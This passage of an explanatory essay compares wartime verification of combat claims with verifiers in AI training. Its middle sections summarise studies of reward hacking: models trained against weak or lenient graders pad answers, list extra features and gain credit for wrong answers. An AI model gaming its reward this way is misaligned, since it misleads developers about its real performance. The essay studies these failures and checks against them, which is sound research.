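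It is hard for outsiders to tell whether units cheat often. One widely shared video alleged a corrupt trade involving the market, but Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, reported in *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* that the "investigation" came from a fake Telegram channel and that a detection service rated its narration 99.3 percent likely to be AI-generated. A sound test of the scheme would compare a random sample of accepted hits with other evidence, such as intercepted casualty reports.

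The audit formula suggests that the incentives for honest reporting are weakest when a false claim looks real on video. Reviewers can watch every clip, but they will miss some of these claims. If they reject 60 percent, and a rejected clip earns nothing but carries no penalty, a unit can still expect 40 percent of the credit for a real kill from each one it sends. A penalty of two thirds of the full credit for each rejected clip would remove that gain.

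Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* reports that the government now also awards units points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation. This should reduce the incentive to neglect work that strike footage can't show, the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, though reviewers may find an evacuation harder to value than a destroyed tank.

### Testing the verifier before it sets the reward

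When developers train an AI model, the verifier is the assessor, and its score is the reward. Unlike a wartime headquarters, developers can repeat the training with a better verifier and compare the results.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with medical and scientific questions. A verifier model graded each answer against a checklist, and the reward was the share of items it credited. Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76 to 82 percent of items, and the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent. At regular intervals, the team measured the share of newly credited items that all three panel members rejected.

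| Verifier used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak verifier had wrongly credited only 10 percent of the medical items. The figure for new credits was much higher because training favours any answer that earns the reward, including answers the verifier credits by mistake. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on answers that a model has learned to write for it. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain.

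A strong verifier could not make up for an incomplete checklist, even though it applied the checklist faithfully. When the panel used the checklist, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of the medical questions. Without the checklist, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted material. The trained model wrote longer answers that covered more but got more facts wrong.

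Mahmoud and colleagues also found that verifiers often treated something an answer implied as though the answer had stated it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the effect of this kind of leniency on a task with an exact answer. Their model had to name the features of a request that led a security program to allow or block it. Since the program was fully known, a computer could calculate which features had mattered. The team trained copies of the model with different verifiers and scored each copy against the exact answer. The untrained model had scored 0.731.

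| What the verifier rewarded | Score the verifier reported | True score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact answer | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Naming the features that mattered, with no deduction for extras | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Getting the decision right, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Two of the verifiers could not detect padding, so the model learned to list features indiscriminately. In one example it named eight when three had determined the decision. The verifier that checked only the decision gave almost every answer full marks from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. The harm from generous verifiers recurred in repeat runs, but its size varied, and these were small models on a narrow task. A language model acting as the verifier did no harm here, despite the evidence that agents' confident wording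 misleads judges. That may be because it only had to identify which features an explanation named, not decide whether to believe a report.

Strict testing matters less in some settings. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model twice, once with about three tests per problem and once with about a hundred. The short set passed the same wrong programs every time. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the short set and failed the long one, and found that 47.57 percent were definitely wrong. The short set raised the model's reported score by about 8 points, but the model trained with the long set did only 0.20 points better on new problems.

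So a loose verifier can exaggerate a model's performance without much changing what the model learns. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were ordinary mistakes that the untrained model already made, and each helped on only one problem. Padding an answer works on every question, which may be why training made it so common. Zhang's models were small and the training was short, so larger models trained for longer might still learn to look for weak tests.

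Both experiments included a quick check that developers could run before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counted those that passed the short tests but failed the long ones. These counts predicted where false rewards would later fall, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Arunkumar and colleagues showed each verifier pairs of explanations whose true quality they knew and recorded how often it preferred the worse one. The verifier that rewarded naming enough features did so 21 percent of the time, and the one that looked only at the decision did no better than chance.

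The Air Force's firing test at Bien Hoa was the same kind of check, but by then crews had claimed thousands of trucks under the untested rule.

### The price of independence

Good evidence often arrives too late to change the decision it concerns. The Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee published its list in February 1947, a year and a half after Japan surrendered. Butt reported within weeks of the last raids he covered, in time to affect the bombing campaign. He could work that quickly only because the aircraft carried cameras before anyone needed the evidence.

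Most of the best checks also depended on access that a losing side would not have had. The Americans could read Japanese shipping lists because Japan had surrendered, and the UN could count launchers because the ceasefire obliged Iraq to declare them. The Gulf War Air Power Survey had no Iraqi records, and its editors contrasted this with the survey of strategic bombing after the Second World War, which could use captured documents. Where an enemy remains in control of the ground, as in Iran, assessors can still be independent of command and reward, but they will have limited evidence.

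Secrecy can keep good evidence even from people on the same side. During World War II the Americans were reading Japanese radio messages that named many of the ships their submarines had sunk and revealed that others had escaped. Alden notes that the analysts compiling the submarine force's results, though a secret internal group, apparently never saw these messages, because protecting the source mattered more than an accurate count. The Army likewise refused to publish its record of each Patriot engagement, saying it would show enemies the system's weaknesses. Such reasons can be good ones. If the US Navy had published accurate news of its submarines, the Japanese would have learned how badly their attacks on them were failing. A command can sometimes limit the harm by giving a few cleared outsiders the full record.

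An assessor may make the same mistakes as the reporter. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made almost the same kinds of mistake. The panel that judged both verifiers also consisted of language models. It agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, but the team could not exclude weaknesses common to all the models. Adding another assessor of the same type would do little about shared weaknesses, so a source that makes different mistakes is more useful. Japanese shipowners' lists had gaps, but the people who kept them had not mistaken the sound of a torpedo exploding early for a hit.
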